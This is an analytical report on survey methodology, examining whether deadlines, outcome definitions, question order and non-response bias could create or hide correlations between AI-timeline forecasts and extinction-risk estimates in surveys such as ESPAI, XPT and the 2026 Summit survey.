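The link weakens as the deadline gets later. For example, the two people might put the chance that advanced AI arrives by 2123, a hundred years after the 2023 ESPAI, at 97% and 50%, while both are sure it will arrive eventually.

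| Chance of an AI catastrophe... | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| before 2100 | 19% | 8% |
| within 100 years of 2023 | 19% | 10% |
| ever | 20% | 20% |

ESPAI's main extinction question has no deadline, one of its variants has a 100-year limit, and the XPT asked about extinction by 2100. Even if the same people answered all three questions, we should expect a different correlation from each.

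The deadline in a question has less effect on the correlation when respondents disagree more about how dangerous AI would be. Suppose half the respondents put the chance of AI arriving by 2100 at 95% and half put it at 40%, and their views on the danger are unrelated to this. If those views have a standard deviation of one natural log unit (a factor of about 2.7), the correlation between the chance of arrival and the logged risk estimate is 0.40. If the standard deviation is a factor of ten, the correlation is 0.18.

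Real opinions about arrival can differ by more than this. In Adamczewski's figures, the chance of HLMI within 40 years was 10% at the 15th percentile and 95% at the 85th. If everyone put the danger at 20% once HLMI arrives, a question with a 40-year deadline would produce risk estimates of 2% and 19%.

The FAOL forecasts are even more divided. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted curves put the probability of FAOL near zero for many respondents and near one for many others. If those respondents thought that only FAOL could cause a catastrophe, their estimates of the risk before 2100 would also form two clusters. An analyst might mistake these clusters for optimists and pessimists, even though the respondents agreed on how dangerous FAOL would be and disagreed only on when it would arrive.

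But a 2100 deadline could create almost none of the correlation in a group where nearly everyone expects AGI long before then, such as people who disagree about whether it will come in 2033 or 2040. The median expert in LEAP gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If we treat that as the chance that AGI arrives by then, the same calculation gives a risk of 16%, not far from the first person's 19%.

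*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the follow-up to the XPT by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, shows how much a deadline can matter. The worried group and the sceptics also estimated the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a very large fall in well-being.

| Period | Worried group, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
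| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The periods don't add up to the last row because the figures are medians. With a deadline of 2100, the worried group's estimate is more than four times the sceptics'. With no deadline, or at least a very distant one, most of the difference disappears. The sceptics expect more trouble after 2100 than the worried group does. One sceptic said they would see the risk very differently if the question were about the three centuries after 2100.

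Applying the multiplication above to the groups' timelines for powerful AI wouldn't have predicted this, since both groups put the probability of its arrival by 2100 at around 90%. The sceptics expected a long delay between AI that beats people at most cognitive work and AI that can do severe damage. They pointed to slow progress in robotics, slow adoption and important tasks that still need humans. The deadline effect therefore depends on when *dangerous* AI arrives, which timeline questions usually don't cover. Adjusting the risk estimates for people's HLMI dates would leave much of the effect in place.

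### What counts as doom

People who give different numbers for "p(doom)" may also have different outcomes in mind. The textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, includes extinction, permanent disempowerment, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among existential risks. Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe much more narrowly, as either extinction or a period of at least a million years in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. If AI systems took control of a booming economy and left billions of people alive but powerless, that would count only under the first definition.

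ESPAI's phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" leaves respondents more room to decide which outcomes count. AI Impacts accepts that it isn't clear which outcomes people imagined. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments, and literal extinction may make up only a small part of the probabilities they gave.

Suppose everyone in a survey believes that AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction and a 20% chance of causing either extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Half of them count a loss of control as disempowerment and answer 20%. The other half count only outcomes about as bad as extinction and answer 3%. Their answers differ by a factor of nearly seven even though their beliefs are identical. If we add real disagreement with a standard deviation of one natural log unit, mixing the two readings multiplies r by 0.73, which lowers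 it more than mixing HLMI and FAOL does.

Unlike ESPAI's experimental versions, the readings weren't assigned at random, and the researchers don't know who used which. People who follow debates about AI safety may be more likely to count a loss of control, and may also expect AI sooner. If 70% of the people with early timelines use the broad reading and only 30% of those with late timelines do, the correlation between early timelines and high risk estimates would be 0.28, even if the two groups don't differ in what they expect to happen.

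The choice of outcome can change which group looks more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group gave a median probability of 12% to AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave the higher median, 4% against 2%, for a large fall in human well-being caused by people misusing AI. If respondents take "doom" to mean misery under a dictator equipped with AI, their answers may not follow the usual pattern.

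The two groups also seem closer in the table above than they do on existential catastrophe, where their final medians were 20% and 0.12%, partly because the table covers a broader set of outcomes. For outcomes by 2100, the broader set reduces the ratio between the groups from 167 to about 5, and extending the period to 1,000 years reduces it to 1.3. But the broader set increases the difference between the groups from 20 percentage points to 27, and the longer period then reduces it to 10. Whether the definition or the deadline matters more therefore depends on whether we compare ratios or differences. For the same reason, a correlation computed from logs can differ from one computed from raw percentages.

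Surveys that define AI risk differently often use different deadlines too. *Existential risk from AI survey results* discusses a surprisingly large difference between two surveys and notes that one asked only about human extinction by 2100 from "superintelligent AI". Respondents to that survey may have thought this covered less than a quarter of the total existential risk from AI.

### Combining survey years

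Between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys, the pooled forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 37 years away to 24. Grace and colleagues report that the mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9% between the same surveys, and the share of people who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. If earlier timelines make people more worried, these risk estimates should have risen.

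The deadline mechanism can't explain the fall, because this question is about the long run and takes the existence of HLMI as given. The change in the sample probably doesn't explain it either, because although the 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. The completion rate rose from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023, so a difference in who finished might have contributed.

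Combining both years would add a weak negative correlation, because the later survey has both earlier dates and lower risks. If the two surveys were the same size, each belief had a spread of one natural log unit, and everyone's risk estimate fell by the same factor as the mean, combining the years would turn a correlation of zero into −0.05. With the actual numbers of people who answered the outcome question, 559 in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, it would be −0.03. Even this probably overstates the effect, because the median risk estimate was 5% in both years.

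The yearly averages are much more misleading on their own. They suggest that earlier timelines go with *less* worry, but they could have moved this way even if the people with the earliest dates were the most worried within each year. Events between the surveys may have affected everyone. After ChatGPT came out and governments began to discuss regulation, researchers could have concluded both that AI was coming sooner and that people were taking its dangers more seriously.

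LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so combining its rounds counts some of them more than once. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question about AI's importance in both rounds would contribute 528 answers. Treating these as answers from 528 separate people would make any correlation look more certain than it is.

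## Does question order tie answers together?

Even when everyone reads the same questions, one answer can influence the next. Someone who has just predicted human-level AI for 2030 may then answer a question about AI risk differently from someone who has just predicted it for 2090. If people adjust their second answer to fit their first, the two answers will be correlated even when the underlying beliefs are not.

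### How one answer affects the next

An earlier question can bring particular considerations to mind. People who give an early date have probably just thought of reasons why AI is advancing quickly, while people who give a late date have probably just thought about what AI can't do. If both groups then estimate the risk based on what they were just thinking about, the correlation between the two answers gets stronger.

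Earlier questions can also set a standard of comparison. After several questions about deepfakes and misinformation, which already exist, extinction may seem remote. If that lowers everyone's estimate of extinction risk by the same proportion, its correlation with their other answers doesn't change.

A number can act as an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Half of ESPAI's respondents gave their timelines as percentages. Someone who has just given an 80% chance of HLMI within 40 years may find 2% oddly small as an answer for extinction. A date like 2045 is a less natural anchor for a percentage, so if anchoring matters much, the correlation between timelines and risk should be stronger among those who answered in percentages.

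People also like to look consistent. Many have heard that early timelines and high risk go together, and someone who believes this may adjust the second answer to match the first. The survey would then partly measure how well known the idea is.

### What a 20% shift does

Suppose people's beliefs about timing and risk are unrelated. To put them on the same scale, we measure each in standard deviations from the average and count early dates and high risks as positive. People answer the timeline question first, then shift their risk answer 20% of the way towards it:

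recorded risk = 0.8 × belief about risk + 0.2 × timeline answer

Someone with an average view of the risk and a date two standard deviations early would record a risk 0.4 standard deviations above average. Across the whole sample, the correlation is

r = 0.2 / √(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.24

The same shift also strengthens a correlation that already exists.

| Shift towards the first answer | True r = 0 | True r = 0.25 | True r = 0.5 |
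|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The average risk estimate stays the same, because people with early dates raise it as much as people with late dates lower it. A researcher who checked for order effects by comparing averages would find none.

Question order can also push answers apart. If people shift their risk answer 20% away from their timeline answer, the two answers will have a correlation of −0.16 even if the underlying beliefs are unrelated.

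### A famous experiment and its replication

The classic evidence that question order can change a correlation comes from Schwarz, Strack and Mai, in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences* (1991). They asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole, in random order. The correlation between the answers was 0.32 when the question about life came first and 0.67 when the question about the relationship came first. By the calculation above, people would have had to shift their answer about life roughly a third of the way towards their answer about the relationship to produce this increase.

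The explanation was that answering the relationship question first made people think about their relationship, so they gave it more weight when judging their life. The theory also predicts a weaker correlation when respondents see the two questions as belonging together. People try not to repeat themselves in conversation, so they may leave the relationship out when judging their life because they have already reported on it. If several specific questions come first, for example about work and leisure as well as the relationship, people take the general question as a request for a summary and include those areas in their judgment. Schwarz and colleagues reported that their experiment supported this account.

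Something similar could happen in an AI survey that asks for the chance of extinction through loss of control and then for the chance of extinction from AI. Some people might take the second question to exclude loss of control. The theory fits questions about timelines and risk less well, since neither is part of the other.

The main result did not replicate. Klein et al. repeated the experiment with 7,460 people in *Many Labs 2* (2018), a project that retested 28 published findings. The correlation was 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. Most of these people had already done other tasks, which might have interfered. But among the 470 who answered these two questions before anything else, as in the original study, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders.

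With 470 people, the replication could still have missed a modest effect. The top of its margin of error corresponds to a rise from 0.32 to 0.47, which would take a shift of about 15%, so even the 20% shift in the worked example is larger than the replication makes plausible. The original sample was small enough that its result was compatible with almost no effect. A defender of the theory could argue that participants in the replication saw the two questions as belonging together, but an effect that disappears so easily would be a weak reason to distrust other surveys.

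A 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi, cited on the researcher's blog Replication Index, also found that earlier questions have only a small effect on answers about life satisfaction, and that the pattern varies between studies.

Klein et al. also retested two findings about subtler influences. One was that people who unscramble sentences about heat become more concerned about global warming than people who unscramble sentences about cold. Among 4,204 people, the two groups were equally concerned. The other was that numbers that happen to appear near a question act as anchors, and the new estimate of that effect was close to zero.

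This doesn't necessarily mean that order effects in AI surveys are negligible. Most people already know how happy they are in their relationship, while few have a settled probability of extinction. The drastic drop in college graduates' estimates may also be partly due to the examples of rare events that came just before the question. A timeline question seems unlikely to have nearly as large an effect, but nobody has measured its effect in the surveys discussed so far.

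### The order of questions in ESPAI

Before giving a date for FAOL, ESPAI's respondents predicted when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and gave a date for that too. Grace and colleagues report that the most common choices were in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and the sciences (77).

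Someone who has just given 2110 as the date for automating mathematicians can hardly give 2050 as the date for automating *all* occupations. The HLMI question didn't follow a question like the one about mathematicians, which may partly explain the gap between the HLMI and all-occupations forecasts.

FAOL dates seem to follow the date for the last occupation to be automated. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the typical date for the last occupation moved about 32 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date for FAOL moved about 38 years earlier. The date for truck drivers barely changed. The first two figures are very uncertain, and a careful respondent would put FAOL close to the last occupation even without being asked about occupations first. To test whether question order matters, AI Impacts could leave out the occupation questions for a random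 half of respondents.

The order probably strengthens the correlation between FAOL dates and the dates for single jobs. It may weaken the correlation between FAOL dates and risk by adding noise to the FAOL dates, since which job comes to mind is partly chance. Two people with the same beliefs may give different FAOL dates if one thinks of a plumber and the other thinks of a physicist.

AI Impacts says that ESPAI's main extinction question comes at the end of the survey. Everyone who answered both this question and the timeline questions had therefore given dates before estimating the risk of extinction. Because this order never varied, the data can't show how much it contributes to the correlation between timelines and risk.

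By that point, respondents had already put a probability on an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI, and anyone who had written 5% had a reason to write 5% again. So the similar medians across ESPAI's risk questions are weaker evidence of a stable belief than they would be if different people had answered each question. But people can't all have copied their earlier answer, since the two questions had quite different means.

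One part of the order did vary. A random half of the respondents rated how concerning they found a list of AI scenarios, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. Comparing the two halves' later answers would show whether thinking about everyday harms makes extinction seem less likely, or thinking about any harm makes it seem more likely. But not all eleven scenarios were everyday harms, since one was a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals.

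Question order could also affect comparisons between years. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions between 2022 and 2023, and the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell over the same period. The new order might explain some of that fall, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

Neither ESPAI nor the Summit survey reports randomising the order of its timing and risk questions. Even randomising might not reveal whether asking them together inflates the correlation. If people adjust their second answer to match their first equally in either order, both groups will show the same inflated correlation. A better test would compare people who answer both questions together with people who answer them on different days. With about 260 people in each group, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a correlation of 0 and one of 0.24. ESPAI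 is large enough for this, but the Summit survey, with 59 respondents, is not.

### The Summit memos

What people read before a survey can have the same effects as an earlier question. Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security could read an agenda and memos by other attendees before they answered the survey. One critic argued that the results therefore partly echoed the reading. Well-known people in the community had written memos urging more work on the danger of humans using AI to seize power, and the organisers had put these on the reading list. The survey then found strong support for directing more resources to that danger.

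One of the organisers agreed that the effect was real but thought the critic had exaggerated it. Some talks and several of the most popular memos emphasised AI-enabled takeover by humans, and some people had read those memos before answering. But the organisers highlighted particular memos only at the beginning. They soon switched to ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones got fewer votes than others. The organiser also thought many attendees had probably answered before the full agenda was out or before they had engaged with the memos, but didn't have complete data on this.

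Submission times could help show whether the memos influenced people's answers. If the people who answered early supported the same priorities as those who answered late, the memos probably made little difference. The comparison would be imperfect, because early respondents may differ from late ones in other ways.

The dispute was about priorities, not timelines or risk estimates. To create a correlation between timelines and risk estimates, the memos would have to change both answers for some attendees and not for others. For example, if half the attendees had read a memo arguing that AI will arrive soon and is likely to end badly, they might have given earlier dates and higher risks than the other half.

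### An hour of argument at Harvard

The Harvard event in March 2026 gives some idea of how far arguments can move risk estimates when people hear them just before answering. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then led a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

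Of the about 180 people who attended, 89 completed the same survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment. The mean, calculated from the range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the topic. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.)

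| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The figures for the experts come from only two people who changed their answer. No control group answered twice without attending the event. Some people would probably have switched ranges anyway, and if that accounts for the six who moved down, it may also account for about six of the 29 who moved up. Others may have felt social pressure to give a higher number after a talk about extinction, although the survey was anonymous. The wish to look consistent could have had the opposite effect, since people had given their first answer only about an hour earlier.

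Before the event, familiarity and risk estimates were not significantly correlated. Afterwards the correlation was −0.25, with the people who reported the most familiarity giving the lowest estimates. An hour of discussion seems to have created a link between the two answers by moving some people more than others. This evidence is weaker because the survey asked about prior familiarity only at the end, when someone whose mind had just changed might have decided that they hadn't known much before.

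A single timeline question should normally have less influence than an hour of argument. The Harvard survey didn't ask about timelines, so we can't tell from it how the event affected the correlation between timelines and risk estimates. But if people who know the arguments well also tend to expect AI sooner, a talk like this one would mostly raise the risk estimates of people who expect AI later, which would weaken the link between early timelines and high risk.

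## What do low response rates do to a correlation?

Most of the researchers who receive AI Impacts' surveys never answer. In 2023, AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The rate in 2022 was 17%. *Non-response bias* is the distortion that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. With about 85% of the researchers missing, this bias could be large.

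The other large survey of AI researchers had a lower response rate, but how much lower depends on who counts as a respondent. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues ran it in summer 2024 and first described it in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they give a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts reports 4% for the same survey, counting only the people whose answers the researchers analysed.

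| | ESPAI 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted as respondents in the results | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

ESPAI did two to four times better on each count, perhaps partly because it paid people $50 and the other survey paid nothing. ESPAI's response rate is not unusual for a survey of its size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

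### Why a low rate is not itself a bias

If every researcher had the same 15% chance of answering, whatever they believed, the respondents would be a random sample. With 2,778 respondents, r would usually be within 0.04 of its true value. Nonresponse causes bias when the chance of answering depends on what people believe, and to bias a correlation, it has to depend on both beliefs in a particular way.

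Imagine 1,000 researchers who each expect AI either early or late and consider the risk either high or low. There are 250 people with each combination, so the two beliefs are unrelated and r is 0. Suppose that 30% of the people who both expect AI early and consider the risk high answer the survey, compared with 10% of everyone else.

| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Early timeline | 75 respondents | 25 respondents |
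| Late timeline | 25 respondents | 25 respondents |

That makes 150 respondents, or 15% overall. In a table like this, we get r by multiplying the numbers along each diagonal, subtracting, and dividing by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

r = (75 × 25 − 25 × 25) / √(100 × 50 × 100 × 50) = 0.25

A correlation of 0.25 among 150 people easily passes the usual test of statistical significance. A larger survey with the same problem would only make the false result look more certain.

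The overall response rate does not itself affect the correlation. If we triple every rate, to 90% and 30%, 45% of people answer and r is still 0.25. A high response rate helps only by limiting how much the groups' rates can differ. If 60% of people answered, the early-and-high group could be at most 2.1 times as likely to answer as the others, and r could not exceed 0.18 in this example.

Other patterns of non-response have very different effects. In each row below, the two beliefs are unrelated among the 1,000 researchers, and half of them consider the risk high.

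| Who answers more often | Early, high | Early, low | Late, high | Late, low | Overall rate | Respondents with high risk | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 50% | 0 |
| People with both beliefs | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 67% | 0.25 |
| Each belief doubles the rate | 24% | 12% | 12% | 6% | 13.5% | 67% | 0 |
| Either belief is enough | 18% | 18% | 18% | 6% | 15% | 60% | −0.25 |
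| People whose beliefs "match" | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 15% | 50% | 0.33 |

If two beliefs are unrelated in the population, the sign of r among respondents depends on two products. The first is the response rate of the early-high group times that of the late-low group, and the second is the same product for the two mixed groups. If the products are equal, r is zero. This happens when each belief multiplies the response rate by the same factor regardless of the other belief. If the first product is larger, r is positive.

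In the surveys in both the second and third rows, two-thirds of respondents consider the risk high and two-thirds expect AI early. An analyst who knew the true averages would find both surveys equally biased, but only one of them has a false correlation.

### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Critics of ESPAI mostly worry that researchers concerned about AI are more likely to take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she generally does with emails from strangers requesting extra work. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard".

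If people who are concerned about AI risk are more likely to respond, the average risk estimate will be distorted much more than the correlation between concern and timelines. Suppose concern triples people's response rate whatever their timeline. Beliefs that are unrelated in the population would then also be unrelated among respondents, and a real correlation would change slightly. For example, if the population were split evenly on both questions with an r of 0.30, r among respondents would be 0.26.

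To create a correlation, the *combination* of beliefs has to matter. There is a plausible reason why it might. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but a century away, or close but harmless, has no urgent reason to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey about it. Someone who thinks it is both close and dangerous does. (This kind of selection is probably far stronger in surveys of the AI safety community, which many people join because of these beliefs.)

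Critics also suspect that sceptics refuse to take part, as Dietterich did after reading the questions. Extra worried people and missing sceptics both raise the average risk estimate, but their effects on the correlation can cancel out. If 30% of the early-high group respond, along with 10% of each mixed group and 3.3% of the late-low group, then 75% of respondents consider the risk high instead of 50%, but r is still 0.

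### AI Impacts' defence

AI Impacts tried to keep the topic from influencing who responded to its surveys. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it linked to earlier ESPAI surveys and gave some of the researchers' names and affiliations, so some people could have guessed that the survey covered risk. In 2022, Katja Grace sent invitations with various logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Initial response rates were 8–9% whichever logo was used. Grace notes that this wasn't a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation varied too.

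Payment gives people a reason to take part even if the subject doesn't interest them. AI Impacts first offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group responded substantially more often, so everyone then got the offer, along with several reminders.

Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. If questions about extinction put sceptics off, more people should have quit when they reached those questions.

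Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Suppose that all 492 had late timelines and low risk estimates, and that the respondents were spread evenly over the four combinations of early or late timelines and high or low risk estimates. The correlation among respondents would then be 0, while the correlation among everyone who opened the survey would be 0.13. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome would fall just below 5%. People who leave early can therefore hide a modest correlation, though this assumption is extreme, since some of the 492 were presumably just busy.

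In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link for explaining why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, and two of them cited consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from other problems. AI Impacts says this could suggest that something like 10% of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions, but considers that unlikely. If it were true, and all of those people held late-and-low views, a true correlation of 0.08 would show up as 0.

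### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

In the most direct check, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents by gender, region, citations, the year they started their PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

| Group | How often they responded | How their answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median extinction risk as academics (5%) |
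| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely as the base rate | Little difference in dates or risk |
| People from Asia | 84% as likely as the base rate | HLMI 11 years earlier, median extinction risk of 10% instead of 5% |

Mitchell was right that senior people answer less often, but this seems to matter little, because seniority has little to do with either belief. Only the last group, researchers who did their undergraduate study in Asia, clearly differs on both beliefs, so having too few of them slightly weakens the correlation. They made up 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question and reported where they had studied. Had they responded at the base rate, they would have made up about 46%, and this regional gap would contribute about a twentieth more to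 the correlation between timelines and risk.

This is reassuring about demographics, but the comparison can't show whether people with different beliefs respond at different rates, because researchers' web pages don't list their p(doom).

### Is threefold selection plausible?

Commenters on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which presents the 2023 results, argued in January 2024 about the size of the bias. One was reluctant to draw any conclusions about AI researchers' views from a 15% response rate, especially on such a loaded subject, and noted that several medical journals expect at least 60%. The commenter suggested inviting about 4,000 people and paying them $100 each. Grace replied that the team had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate".

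Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned how large the bias could be. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If such people were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 20%. Christiano found a threefold difference implausibly large for a survey that people knew only to be about progress in AI. The largest differences in response rates between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold, and a similar difference between people with different opinions would put the true share at about 30%.

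Christiano added that even a twofold effect would face the "piranha problem", a statistician's term for the difficulty of having many large, independent influences on the same behaviour. If views about AI risk doubled the response rate, many other traits should have effects as large, but they can't all be that strong.

I think Christiano is probably right about the threefold figure, although demographics are an imperfect guide. People's opinions about a subject affect their willingness to answer questions about it more directly than their gender or employer does. The vague invitation weakens this effect, but the earlier surveys had received a lot of publicity by 2023.

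The same ratios can be applied to the two-by-two example. If the early-and-high group is k times as likely to answer as everyone else, the false correlation is

r = (k − 1) / (2 × (k + 1))

This gives a correlation of 0.25 for a threefold difference, 0.17 for a twofold one and 0.10 for Christiano's 1.5. So even selection that he considers plausible could produce a weak correlation between beliefs that are otherwise uncorrelated, if it depends on the combination of beliefs.

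In Christiano's view, a bigger complication was that typical respondents hadn't thought very seriously about the impact of AI. That also affects the correlation, because hasty answers are noisier.

### A correct median with a wrong correlation

AI Impacts' strongest argument is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median extinction risk as the whole sample, 5%. These respondents answered "very little" or "a little" when ESPAI asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal", which the survey described as having a particular interest in the topic. People who have given a subject so little thought are unlikely to take a survey because they are alarmed about it, so enthusiasts can't be keeping the median at 5%.

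The median is less reliable if opinions also affect whether casual respondents take part. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If they were 1.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true median would be slightly below 5%. The overall picture would hardly change, since many researchers would still see a substantial risk.

None of this directly tests the correlation. In the last row of the table of response patterns, people whose beliefs "match" are twice as likely to answer. Perhaps those who expect danger soon and those who expect neither danger nor rapid progress have a clear view to report, while people with mixed views find the questions awkward. Half of the respondents consider the risk high and half expect AI early, exactly as in the population, but r is 0.33 when it should be 0.

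The small number of enthusiasts somewhat limits how much over-representing them can inflate the correlation. Suppose the keenest 10.3% of respondents give dates one standard deviation earlier and risks one standard deviation higher than everyone else, and the two beliefs are otherwise unrelated. The gap between the groups then produces an r of 0.08. If enthusiasts were three times as likely to answer, their true share would be just under 4% and the true r would be 0.03, so over-representing them would have added only 0.05. But if they differed from everyone else by two standard deviations on both questions, over-representing them would raise r from 0.12 to 0.27.

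A gap of two standard deviations seems too large for ESPAI's risk estimates. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median extinction risk of 9%, while those who had thought little gave 5%. That difference is much smaller than the usual spread of opinion, although the most interested tenth might differ more.

The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could check whether timelines and risk are about as strongly correlated among respondents who had thought little about the subject as in the whole sample. If they are, enthusiasts are probably not creating the correlation. To learn about the people who never answered, researchers would need to follow up with some of them.

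### A table that doesn't add up

One published comparison makes the people who had thought about the subject look far more worried. A table in the appendix of the journal paper gives the share of each group who put more than 10% on an extreme outcome:

| | Thought little (621 people) | Thought a lot (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% on "extremely good" | 68% | 41% |
| More than 10% on "extremely bad" | 34% | 71% |

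The 71% figure contradicts the next table in the same appendix, which gives a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes among those who had thought more. If 71% of them had answered above 10%, their median would be above 10% too. If the 71% were right, it would matter a great deal whether people who think about AI are over-represented.

The figure doesn't fit the overall result either. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question, 38%, or about 1,030, gave an answer of at least 10%. The table's two groups would account for about 1,000 of them, leaving roughly 30 among the 970 or so others, mostly people who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought. It is hard to believe that only 3% of these others gave an answer of at least 10% when 34% of those who had thought less and 71% of those who had thought more did.

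The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same four percentages, so comparing the two versions doesn't resolve the discrepancy. Someone may have swapped the 41% and the 71%. Then 41% of those who had thought a lot would have given a high probability to an extremely bad outcome, which fits the overall 38%. If "more than 10%" also meant "at least 10%", all four figures would agree with the published medians. This is only a guess, and the table's caption describes the numbers as printed. Until someone checks the figures against the raw data, the 71% is not usable evidence that people who think more about AI are more worried. The medians of 9% and 5% on the extinction question still suggest a difference, but a much smaller one.

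## What can surveys of the AI safety community show?

Observers who say that early timelines and high risk estimates go together often have people who work on AI safety in mind. Surveys of this community have a selection problem because the beliefs that researchers want to correlate affect who belongs to it. Someone who expects AGI in 2090, or expects it to be harmless, has little reason to spend a career on preventing an AI catastrophe.

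### The Summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security. In February 2026, before the meeting, the organisers asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, and for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, which is close to ESPAI's FAOL but a little easier to reach. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

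| | Median | Mean | Middle half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year with a 25% chance of AGI (48 people) | 2030 | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |
| Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

The organisers reported a correlation of −0.25 between the AGI year and the risk, which is +0.25 in this report's convention. Attendees who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the link is weak. If the dates roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is just under four years. Someone whose date was four years earlier than average would typically have given a risk about six percentage points higher than average, which is small relative to the risk estimates' standard deviation of 24 points. With only 59 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to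 close to 0.5.

The risk question didn't mention AI. One respondent thought most of the danger came from side effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Most attendees probably had AI mainly in mind, but any risk they added for other causes would weaken the correlation between risk estimates and AGI timelines, because that risk has little to do with when AGI arrives. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another wouldn't call a future disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it.

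The AGI question also didn't specify whether physical work counted, but this probably had little effect on the correlation. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if only computer jobs counted. Even if half the attendees had ignored physical work and given dates two years earlier as a result, the correlation would have fallen only from about 0.26 to 0.25.

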